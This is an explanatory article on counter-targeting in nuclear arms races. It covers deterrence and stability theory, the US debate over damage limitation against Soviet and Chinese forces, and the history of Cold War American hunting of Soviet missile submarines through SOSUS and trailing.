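# Counter-Targeting of Verification and Stabilising Capabilities in Arms Races

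## Second-strike forces, warning sensors and treaty monitoring

Counter-targeting is action against the assets that make a rivalry between armed states less dangerous. Some of these assets discourage surprise attack, such as submarines that can retaliate after one and satellites and radars that detect one in progress. Others, such as reconnaissance satellites and inspectors, let each side check whether the other is keeping to a treaty. A state counter-targets these assets when it destroys them, holds them at risk, blinds or deceives them, or denies them access. Most historical examples come from the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. If states ever agree to limit artificial intelligence, those agreements would also need monitoring, which rivals could attack in similar ways.

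### Deterrence by retaliation

No state can count on stopping a large nuclear attack, so each tries to deter its rival by convincing it that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, and strategists usually mean one intended to weaken or prevent retaliation. A second strike is the retaliation, and a second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used in response. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities.

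Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself give a state a second-strike capability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles, which assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. He put the chance that any one of those bombers would survive an attack at about one in a million, even if the owner dispersed them to ten sites and sheltered them well.

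He then listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. An enemy can concentrate on whichever hurdle the force seems least able to clear. For example, cutting a submarine's communications may help an attacker as much as sinking it would, while the cut lasts.

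Schelling (1980) gave the standard test of stability in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but it was not certain that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. That reason would disappear if both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim.

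This leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that missiles that can hit only cities are less destabilising than weapons that can seek out missiles and bombers. Only the second kind gives its owner a reason to strike first, because it can reduce the opponent's retaliation.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines crisis stability narrowly, as a situation in which neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. This definition does not cover a state that attacks for conquest.

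Schelling expressed the pressure in a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. Each side also thinks there is a probability *P* that the other will attack irrationally. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is the better choice as long as

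*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, each side can tolerate an estimated chance below 0.5 that the other will attack. With *h* at 0.9, an estimate slightly above 0.1 is enough to make attacking the better choice. If even one side crosses the limit, the other can foresee the attack and will try to strike first. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q*, the condition relaxes to *P* < 1 − *Qh*. Schelling concluded that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even paying to improve its enemy's alarm system.

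A retaliatory force that can survive an attack keeps *h* low, because the attacker would still suffer retaliation, and working sensors keep *Q* low. Threatening the force raises *h*, and blinding the sensors raises *Q*.

Models like this leave out a good deal. Acton points out that Cold War modellers concentrated on what they could measure, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, and neglected emotion, bad advice and misperception. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike, which only Russia could come close to carrying out in a war with the United States.

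Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons out of fear of being at a disadvantage if the other side strikes first. Acton treats it as crisis stability over a longer timescale. A state that feels vulnerable can raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to Acton, this helped push him to send missiles to Cuba, and worry about survival also seems to have motivated his decision to expand the long-range force.

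Stability in this sense does not always mean fewer weapons. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 missiles left over for retaliation, facing an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them:

| Missiles the defender starts with | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over one half | just over 200 |
| 400 | over three quarters | more than 800 |
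| 800 | over seven eighths | more than 2,400 |

He warned that this simplified duel was not a general argument for arms races. Still, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) reached a compatible result for the American and Soviet forces of their day in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. They found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the weapons' type and posture mattered more.

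"Strategic stability" usually covers both ideas, as it does in Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined it more narrowly, as the absence of incentives to launch a first nuclear strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Critics have long found the notion naive. Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected in 1988 that mistakenly expecting an attack is not the main reason countries go to war. Acton accepts that politics drives most conflict. He claims only that once politics has brought two nuclear states to the brink of war, it is better that neither feels pushed into it by the weakness of its own forces. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises the harder problem that the United States pursued stability and coercion together, though the two often required different forces.

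### Missile submarines

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles. It can survive a first strike because an attacker has to find it before aiming at it, whereas a silo or an airfield can be photographed and targeted in advance. When the American Polaris boats were still new, Schelling argued that a country with undetectable submarines does not need to strike first, because it can still retaliate after an attack. He thought the United States should perhaps welcome such boats on both sides, since a Soviet Union confident that it could retaliate would have less cause to attack in a panic. The US Navy was then urgently seeking better ways to detect submarines. Schelling accepted that it had to, if only to learn what the Soviets might discover, but he hoped the problem had no solution.

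Submarines can also slow an arms race. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so one side's new silos threaten the other's. Submarine-launched missiles are little use for finding submarines, so each side can add boats without endangering the other's. This advantage shrinks if submarine-launched missiles become accurate enough to destroy silos.

### Warning satellites and radars

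Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground-based radars then track the missile. Hersman, Younis and colleagues write in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that these systems give leaders more time to decide and help them tell a real attack from a false alarm. The Cold War versions alarmed rivals very little because they worked from long range, outside the other side's territory, and offered little help to anyone planning a first strike.

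A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. In Schelling's example, an operator may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an aircraft and set off a "retaliation" against an enemy who has not attacked. For a given quality of equipment, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid of surprise will accept weaker evidence of an attack, and so becomes more dangerous to its rival. Better sensors can reduce both errors. A state therefore has a reason to want its rival's sensors to keep working, because without them a frightened government would have to judge whether it was under attack on worse evidence.

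### Treaty monitoring

Arms-control treaties add a third kind of asset, the means of monitoring what the other side builds and deploys. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that the United States and Russia each rely chiefly on national technical means (NTM), which are their own reconnaissance satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment. Since the 1980s, treaties have also required the two countries to exchange data about their forces and admit inspectors to check it. Both countries would fly the satellites without a treaty because they also use them for ordinary intelligence, but inspectors can work only where a treaty admits them.

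The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of data relevant to an obligation, from verification, which involves a judgement at the political level about whether a party is complying. In Woolf's account, between the two, analysts compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities, some of which always remain. If leaders then conclude that the other side has broken the treaty, they must decide whether to seek an explanation, demand a correction or do something else.

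An attacker can therefore damage verification without targeting the people who judge compliance. It only has to reduce their evidence, because they will become suspicious when they have too little.

No treaty promises perfect detection, and the usual American standard has been to catch militarily significant violations early enough to respond. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that Washington and Moscow apparently valued the predictability the treaties gave them, even when the treaties hardly changed their plans. A state that can count its rival's missiles has less need to build extra weapons in case the rival has more than it estimates. It is uncertain how much restraint the treaties themselves produced, since Podvig and Woolf see the deep cuts agreed in 1987 and 1991 as a result of better relations rather than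 their cause.

### Four forms of counter-targeting

Action against any of these assets can take four forms:

- Destroying the asset is the plainest. Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, warn that an attack on the satellites a country uses for sensing and communication could be the opening stage of a first strike.
- Holding it at risk means being able to destroy it at a time of one's choosing. An attack submarine that trails a missile submarine does this without firing.
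- Blinding or deceiving it leaves the asset intact and spoils what it collects. A state can encrypt the radio data that its missiles send back during test flights, so that the other side's listening stations record signals they cannot read.
- Denying access keeps a sensor or a person out of the place they need to observe. In 1955 the United States proposed that the two superpowers allow flights over each other's territory to check for attack preparations. The Soviet Union refused, arguing, according to the encyclopedia entry *Strategic stability*, that the information could help a surprise attack.

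The Soviet objection had some logic. A country that hides its mobile missiles from photography is protecting its second strike, and *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, suggested that two rivals might agree to give up certain kinds of surveillance for that purpose. The term "counter-targeting" describes what a state does to an asset, not whether the act makes war more likely.

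### Two hard cases

A radar that detects incoming missiles may also help to shoot them down. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred nationwide missile defences, therefore required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could not follow missiles passing overhead or guide interceptors towards them. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the site broke the treaty, that the Soviets had chosen it for convenience, and that the radar was for early warning and would have been unsuitable for running a missile defence. Moscow first called it a space-surveillance radar and later admitted the violation. The dispute shows that a radar's hardware may not settle what it is for, since a radar that reassures its owner can look to a rival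 like part of a defence against retaliation.

A radar may both warn of nuclear attack and guide air defence in a conventional war. An enemy air force could then want to destroy it simply to protect its own pilots. The owner would still lose part of its nuclear warning, and might mistake the strike for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack. Hersman and colleagues call this mixing of nuclear and conventional functions entanglement, and date its growth in American systems from about 1990. The strike counts as counter-targeting because it weakens the owner's warning, whatever the air force intended.

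Missile submarines are a hard case for a different reason. Schelling wrote that they might be especially good at surviving and retaliating, or at getting close for a strike without warning. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. Acton recounts that the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them, because missiles fired from so close could have caught the bombers on the ground. In mid-ocean, the same submarines would have threatened those bases far less and could still have retaliated.

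Whether an asset is stabilising depends on which two rivals are involved, where it operates and what it can reach. The answer can also change over time. Schelling expected that a satellite welcomed for its warnings one year might look like a targeting aid the next. A navy that hunts a rival's missile submarine off its own coast to keep its country's bombers safe is protecting one second-strike force by threatening another.

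## Why a state threatens the forces that deter it

The superpowers continued their arms race through the 1970s, after both had reached mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, and his "theory of the nuclear revolution" holds that further competition under MAD gains neither side anything. Trying to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces also looks self-defeating if forces that can survive a first strike keep both sides from launching one. *The revolution that failed* (Green, 2020) sets out to explain why the race continued.

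The usual justification is damage limitation: reducing the harm an enemy could do in a nuclear war, chiefly by destroying its weapons before it uses them. The full argument has four premises: deterrence may fail; if it does, destroying enemy weapons would save lives; the ability to destroy them gives a state leverage before any war; and destroying them is feasible enough to be worth the cost.

Much of the recent debate concerns the United States and China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) think Washington should give up its strategy of limiting the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They write that this strategy would require attacks on China's missiles, submarines and command system, and then missile defences against whatever China still managed to launch.

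### Deterrence may fail

Deterrence works on a leader who is comparing an attack with no attack. In a severe crisis, Glaser and Fetter point out, she may instead face a choice like the one in Schelling's gunfight. She can wait and possibly suffer a first strike, or attack and certainly suffer a second strike that her attack has weakened. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) adds that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts believe.

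The historical record gives some reason for confidence. Craig and Amadae (2021) note in *The myth of the nuclear revolution* that the United States had massive nuclear superiority during the Berlin and Cuban crises but still made major concessions to avoid war. American and Soviet leaders then avoided direct showdowns for the rest of the Cold War. Glaser and Fetter see no obvious reason for China to attack the United States out of the blue.

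But a handful of crises cannot show that deterrence never fails, and Glaser and Fetter accept that even a very unlikely nuclear war deserves planning because it could be wholly catastrophic. The premise therefore holds in a weak form, but preparing for failure may also make failure more likely. Glaser and Fetter think it does, since both sides would feel pressure to act early in a crisis.

### Destroying weapons would save lives

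In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Officials calculated that this would require 200 one-megaton warheads, counting the effects of blast but not fire. Glaser and Fetter report later estimates that, with fire included, about 70 such warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population and about 40 would kill a fifth of the American population.

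Glaser and Fetter give a range for how much of this damage a state must prevent before it has gained anything. Their most lenient standard for damage limitation is keeping an attack on cities below 40 megatons, and their most demanding is keeping it below ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national output.

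The political scientist Matthew Kroenig rejects any such threshold. He argues in a letter that any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible, and that saving millions of lives matters at every level of destruction. Glaser and Fetter reply that the people saved might face famine and disease in a country that no longer functioned. Saving them would still have value, but the programme could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade and would help only in a very unlikely war. Their more serious objection is that the programme would make that war more likely.

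Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that last point. Suppose a nuclear war would kill *D* people without the capability and *d* people with it, and that acquiring the capability raises the probability of war from *p* to *q*. Expected deaths fall only if

*q*/*p* < *D*/*d*.

In the late 1960s Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told President Johnson that a first strike combined with missile defences might cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. If 40 million still died, the capability would reduce expected American deaths unless it made war at least three times as likely. If it saved only a tenth of the victims, an 11% rise in the probability of war would cancel the benefit. Kroenig is right that no magic threshold exists, but that doesn't make every saving worth pursuing. The dispute has lasted partly because nobody can measure *q*/*p*, the probability of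 war with the capability divided by the probability without it.

### The threat gives leverage beforehand

Clifford also concluded that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if American deaths fell that far. Glaser and Fetter think this is probably wrong. They ask what a president would do if it risked 10 to 40 million American deaths but not if it risked 120 million. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that real leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder".

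Green and Long instead treat a crisis as a contest in risk-taking, in which every step carries some chance of catastrophe and the side that tolerates more risk tends to prevail. A state with some hope of limiting the damage can tolerate more risk. It doesn't need to be certain of success, as long as its rival believes it would be more willing to gamble in desperation. Kroenig adds that no nuclear-armed state has ever made a militarised demand of a state with nuclear superiority. However, there are few nuclear powers, and the one with nuclear superiority has often been stronger in other ways too.

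Glaser and Fetter accept the logic but expect the effect to be small while the United States remains highly vulnerable. The effect should be greatest for the defence of allies, since a threat to fight a nuclear war for Japan is harder to believe than one for California. But they think American and Japanese conventional forces can already deter an attack on Japan. Green and Long answer that China would probably start a confrontation only over something it considered vital, and would already have discounted the conventional balance. Glaser and Fetter find that scenario extremely unlikely, except possibly over Taiwan.

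Green's book extends the argument to peacetime. He calls the nuclear balance delicate because small technical changes can create great uncertainty about how a war would end. Wohlstetter had insisted that a retaliatory force must clear all six of his hurdles, but Green argues that a state can benefit from progress on a single hurdle, even if it never escapes the stalemate. A rival that loses confidence in its submarines may become more cautious, and must spend money fixing them. Green concludes from a large body of declassified documents that American civilian leaders chose to compete for such reasons and were not simply giving in to the armed forces. They used arms control to cap the number of weapons, which moved the race towards quality, where American technology had the advantage.

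The reviews in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) are admiring but divided. The historian Marc Trachtenberg finds the case convincing. Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese nuclear strategy, finds little evidence in the documents that American leaders had worked out how a better arsenal would make Moscow back down while some American cities remained at risk. She also points to China, which for decades kept a small force and seemed to see no benefit in matching the superpowers. Green concedes that his theory cannot explain China's Cold War policy.

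Other critics question whether a state's behaviour shows that it had good reasons for it. Craig and Amadae, reviewing a later book by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that makes a similar argument, observe that a government can keep a mistaken policy for decades. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and regarded South Vietnam's survival as a core interest for about twenty. Perkovich (2021) objects in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory. On balance, Green's archival sources are better evidence of what American leaders hoped to gain than of what they gained.

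### The task is feasible enough to be worth its cost

For much of the Cold War, defenders of MAD could say that a disarming strike was impossible. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making such a strike possible, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief by Lieber and Press, puts the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. If one warhead were aimed at each of 200 silos, the expected number of survivors would be 182 at the 1985 rate and 20 at the 2017 rate. Aiming a second warhead at each silo would reduce the 20 to two, if the chances of failure are independent. They also think that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster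 data processing are making mobile missiles and submarines harder to hide.

Glaser and Fetter also judged silos vulnerable. They estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that an American first strike would destroy all of the about 20 silo-based missiles that China had in 2016 that could reach American cities. They judged China's submarines highly vulnerable too, because the boats were noisy and had to sail for almost two weeks to come within range of the continental United States.

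China's 25 or so long-range mobile missiles were the difficulty, because mobile launchers are hard to find and destroy. In 1991 the United States flew roughly 1,000 sorties against Iraq's 30 or so mobile launchers without one confirmed kill. Glaser and Fetter expected the Chinese missiles to survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis and operated them well. With 80% reliability, 20 would launch successfully. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 30% chance of hitting, about ten warheads would get through, and more if China used decoys or attacked the tracking radars.

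Green and Long criticise analyses that stop at China's countermeasures, as though the United States could not respond, and call this the "fallacy of the last move". Sensors that work at many wavelengths might distinguish a decoy from a missile. Tunnels have entrances that an attacker can find and hit. Missile crews on the road have to coordinate fuel and rest, and each radio message may reveal their location.

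In reply, Glaser and Fetter worked out a case that favours the attacker. A launcher driving at 65 kilometres an hour over flat desert could be anywhere within about 3,300 square kilometres when a missile arrived half an hour later. The entire American ballistic missile force would cover 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometres, enough to destroy only 8 to 20 such launchers. Mobility therefore protects launchers well against blind bombardment, but it would not protect them from an attacker that could track them continuously and redirect warheads in flight. The United States had declined to build missiles that accept new instructions after launch, for fear that an enemy would jam or divert them.

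China has since built a much larger force. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) puts its deployed arsenal at about 350 deliverable warheads, on course for 700 within a few years, and cites a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Not all of these can reach the United States, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2016. They support Glaser and Fetter's expectation that China could outbuild an American effort to disarm it, but they don't show that the American effort caused the build-up.

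The two camps also weigh the drawbacks differently. Glaser and Fetter include a radar satellite network that would cost at least $100 billion, an arms race, and worse relations with China. Lieber and Press think an arms race is nearly inevitable, because the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war whatever its nuclear policy. If so, restraint would achieve little. This argument is weaker for systems with few other uses, such as a large national missile defence.

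### Ten submarines and one shared weakness

An average can leave out what matters most to an attacker. If a state has ten missile submarines at sea and its rival has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, the state loses nine on average and keeps one.

If the ten hunts are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one boat survives. Now suppose that all the boats share a single weakness. The rival may have broken the code they use to report their positions, or built a sensor that picks up a sound common to the class. The method then has a 90% chance of sinking all ten boats and a 10% chance of sinking none.

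| Boats that survive | Independent hunts | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| One | 39% | 0% |
| Two | 19% | 0% |
| Three to nine | 7% | 0% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 10% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |

The average loss is the same, but the chance of facing no retaliation from the sea rises from 35% to 90%. To get the same result from independent hunts, the rival would need a success rate of about 99% against each boat. A sensor or code breach that exposes the whole fleet therefore helps the rival much more than a modest improvement in every hunt. Building more boats does not fix a shared weakness. With 20 submarines, the chance that at least one survives is 88% if the hunts are independent, but still 10% if the boats share the weakness.

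Real cases would fall between the two. If a breach had an 80% chance of exposing the whole fleet, and each boat otherwise faced an independent 50% chance of being sunk, the average loss would again be nine boats in ten. At least one would survive about 20% of the time. American intelligence did look for weaknesses shared across Soviet forces. One was the undersea communication lines, which it tapped, according to Green and Long. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their wider research on how the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, but warned that such success makes a first strike more tempting.

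The defender's best protection is to have several kinds of forces. Glaser, in his review for Talmadge and colleagues, explains that supporters of MAD wanted the United States to keep land-based missiles, sea-based missiles and bombers so that the defeat of one would not disable the others. A flaw in Soviet submarines might have exposed every boat, but he notes that Soviet land-based missiles were highly survivable for most of the period when the submarines were weakest.

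Even one surviving submarine may be enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an "optimistic" school, which holds that a vulnerable arsenal still has a large deterrent effect because an attacker would fear even a small chance of retaliation. Glaser and Fetter estimate that the warheads on a single American submarine could kill more than 80 million people in China. In 2016, a Chinese submarine carried only 12 missiles with one warhead each. If 80% of them worked and no defences intercepted them, nine or ten warheads would reach their targets, close to the ten that Glaser and Fetter use as their demanding threshold.

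To retaliate, the surviving submarine would still have to receive an order and get within range. A threat that would deter a leader in peacetime also might not deter one who believed a full attack was already coming, since she might prefer retaliation from one submarine to an attack by ten.

### Three motives

A state that threatens its rival's retaliatory force may be seeking to limit damage, gain bargaining power, or secure an ordinary military advantage that harms stability as a by-product. Governments often mix these motives, but the motives lead to different behaviour.

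A state pursuing deliberate damage limitation aims to destroy as many of its rival's weapons as possible. Commander James Tritten of the US Navy made the case for this openly in a Cold War essay for the Naval Submarine League. He argued that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction and were preparing to limit damage to their own country, so an American president should have the option of sinking Soviet missile submarines if deterrence failed. Talmadge (2019) cautions, in the case of China, that an American preference for damage limitation does not mean Washington intends to start a nuclear war. A planner seeking to limit damage has good reason to keep a code breach secret, because the rival would change the code on learning of it.

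A state that wants to put pressure on a rival in bargaining, by contrast, has to reveal or hint at some of what it can do, because a threat the rival knows nothing about cannot make it cautious. Partial success is enough if it unsettles the rival or forces it into expensive repairs. The same motive can lead a state to make treaty monitoring harder. Cunningham repeats an account from Green's book that James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that "they increase the problems of verification".

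A state sometimes threatens another's deterrent as a by-product of other plans. Glaser and Fetter write that until recently the United States could have destroyed the vast majority of China's strategic nuclear force, though it had not acquired that ability through a dedicated effort. The sensors and precise weapons that an air force buys for conventional war can also find and hit nuclear missiles. Green and Long doubt that the United States could reassure China by renouncing damage limitation, because it would keep buying much of the same equipment for other reasons. They cite China's hostility to THAAD, an American missile defence system then planned for South Korea. Glaser and Fetter agree with them that the system could not threaten China's ability to strike the United States.

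A state's motive for threatening these forces affects what it might agree to give up. Jimmy Carter supported the idea of ocean sanctuaries in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. Tritten objected that sanctuaries would bring back mutual assured destruction, which is an argument for damage limitation. He also objected that they would restrict the navy's other missions and intelligence collection. A government with no wish to sink missile submarines could still reject a sanctuary for the second reason.

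## Cold War campaigns against missile submarines

The ocean sanctuaries that Carter supported would have restricted anti-submarine operations that were already well under way. From the 1960s the US Navy practised strategic anti-submarine warfare, which means finding and threatening an enemy's missile submarines rather than protecting one's own shipping. The Navy relied mainly on sound because light and most radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, while low-frequency sound from a pump or propeller can cross an ocean.

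### Sound in the deep ocean

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe how sound in the ocean slows as it descends from the warm surface into colder water, until at a certain depth the rising pressure makes it speed up again. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, from both above and below, so much of the sound stays inside this layer, called the deep sound channel.

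The channel greatly increases the range at which a submarine can be heard. Sound that spreads equally in all directions is 10,000 times weaker at 100 miles than at one mile. Sound that the channel confines to a flat layer is only 100 times weaker, apart from what the water absorbs. Low-frequency sound travels furthest because seawater absorbs little of it.

Nuclear submarines produced many low-frequency tones. In *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, Cote (2000) explains that diesel submarines were loud only when they ran their engines near the surface to recharge their batteries. Early nuclear submarines were loud all the time because the pumps that cooled their reactors never stopped. Their gears and propellers added other tones.

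The US Navy exploited this with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of underwater microphones (hydrophones) on the seabed. The original arrays had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable, laid at the depth of the sound channel. They had to be long because an array must span several wavelengths for operators to tell which direction a sound is coming from, and low-frequency sound has long wavelengths, about 100 feet at 50 cycles per second. Combining the signals from all the hydrophones also cancels much of the noise from other directions.

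That still left the noise coming from the same direction as the submarine. A pump produces sound at a few fixed frequencies, while ocean noise is spread across all frequencies, so engineers split the incoming sound into narrow bands. If a receiver takes in a band 1,000 cycles wide with evenly spread noise, a filter one cycle wide, tuned to the pump, lets through all of the pump's note and only a thousandth of the noise. Operators can also average the sound in each band over time. A steady note of strength *y* raises a band's average from *x* to *x* + *y*, so they can look for bands that stay high. Early experiments had picked up surface ships at roughly 100 miles. With narrow-band filtering, Cote writes, the same arrays could sometimes detect a submarine across an entire ocean basin.

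The Navy installed a test array in the Bahamas in 1951 and had covered both American coasts and Hawaii by 1958. In 1961 the east coast arrays tracked the *George Washington*, one of the Navy's own missile submarines, all the way to the United Kingdom. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, more than 3,000 miles away.

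### From a detection to a trail

A single array gave only a submarine's direction. If several arrays picked up the same boat, operators could estimate its position, but the area to search could still be very large. Many contacts turned out to be merchant ships or marine life. The system also missed boats. In October 1962 the Navy detected five submarines that the Soviet Union had sent to the Caribbean only when they met the American ships enforcing the quarantine of Cuba.

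Geography made the search easier. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so boats from the northern bases had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get within range of American targets. In 1965 the Navy decided to lay arrays there. Aircraft and attack submarines (nuclear-powered submarines built to hunt ships and other submarines) could then wait near the gap for a SOSUS report.

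A patrol aircraft dropped sonobuoys in the search area, floating hydrophones that radio back what they pick up. Later models also gave the direction of the sound, so the crew could locate a submarine where the bearings from two or more buoys crossed. They could then fly over the submarine, confirm the contact with a magnetic detector and, in wartime, drop a homing torpedo.

An attack submarine could stay with its target for much longer. It approached from behind, where the target's own noise masked the sound of its pursuer, and followed at short range. Cote credits the American Sturgeon class, which entered service in 1967, with making this routine. These boats were much quieter than their targets, and a large spherical sonar in the bow gave the crew a wide field of view. Some trails lasted for a whole Soviet patrol. If the American boat lost contact, SOSUS and the patrol aircraft often found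 the target again and directed the submarine back to it. Long and Green, citing a popular history of submarine espionage, report that American boats collided with submarines they were trailing at least three times in 1970.

The purpose was damage limitation. Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper, who directed the Navy's anti-submarine research, said the Navy wanted to destroy Soviet missiles, or the means of launching them, before launch.

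The same equipment helped protect America's own second-strike force. Designers tried to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect, and the arrays often picked up noise from worn or badly mounted machinery. Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress in 1965 that the resulting lead in quietness came from many small engineering steps rather than secret technology, and that he expected the Soviets to take the same steps eventually.

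### Longer-range missiles and the bastions

The Soviet Yankee class, which began deploying in 1968, had to patrol beyond the American barriers. An American admiral compared these boats to a "tethered goat". By the mid-1970s the Soviet navy had moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the Yankees.

In 1973 the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class of submarines, whose longer-range missiles could fly about 4,000 miles. A Delta in the Barents Sea could hit the United States without passing through the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap or crossing the SOSUS barriers in the Atlantic. The Soviets eventually deployed 42 Deltas, some of which could patrol under the Arctic ice.

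The boats could also now stay in a bastion, an area of defended home waters where a navy keeps its missile submarines. Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, thinks it nearly certain that the Soviet bastions were operating by 1973. In articles published in 1972 and 1973, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, described a force that would hold its missiles back from the first nuclear strikes to deter further attacks and help Moscow dictate the terms of peace. The rest of the fleet had to protect that reserve.

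*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) summarises a 1982 American intelligence estimate in which analysts expected the Soviets to use virtually all of their Northern and Pacific Fleets, and perhaps two-thirds of their attack submarines, to defend home waters. The Soviet navy would hold seas such as the Barents and the Sea of Okhotsk and contest a zone reaching about 2,000 kilometres out. Part of that effort was aimed at American aircraft carriers, which could also launch nuclear strikes.

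Listening was harder in the bastions. Most of the water was too shallow for the deep sound channel, so American submarines had to get much closer to Soviet submarines to detect them. But Cote notes that the Barents Sea has a smooth floor that reflects sound well, and that submariners who worked there often praised the conditions.

The Americans adapted to the shallower water. Their attack submarines could wait outside a Soviet port and detect a missile submarine as it left. Specialised ships towed long hydrophone arrays through northern waters, and the Navy acquired sensors it could drop quickly to form a temporary listening field on the seabed. Satellites recorded when boats left port and returned. American taps on Soviet undersea cables, reportedly in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, would also have revealed the timing and tactics of patrols.

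### Quieter hulls and the Walker spy ring

From the early 1960s, American engineers expected the Soviets to build quiet nuclear submarines, and they were wrong for almost twenty years. Cote quotes an official who recalled that the technical community had staked its reputation on the Delta being quiet in 1976 and lost a lot of credibility when it was not.

Quieting a submarine is slow because it has so many sources of noise. The American attack submarine *Gurnard* was surprisingly loud because of many small defects in parts that contractors had supplied and the shipyard had not checked well enough. The Navy found no flaw in the design. The Soviet navy had less power to enforce strict quality control, since its shipyards belonged to separate and powerful ministries.

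The change came with the Victor III attack submarine, which first deployed in 1978. Its builders probably mounted the machinery on rafts that kept vibration from reaching the hull. American forces towing the right kind of sonar array could still detect the very low-frequency sound of its propeller blades. The Soviets then obtained computer-controlled milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba that could cut quieter propellers. By the mid-1980s they had the Akula class, which could evade SOSUS. One participant in the hunt recalled several incidents in which "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and track a single submarine.

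Soviet missile submarines benefited less from quieting than the attack submarines that guarded them in the bastions. They remained louder than the best Soviet attack submarines, and Cote believes American submarines could probably still trail them in the 1980s.

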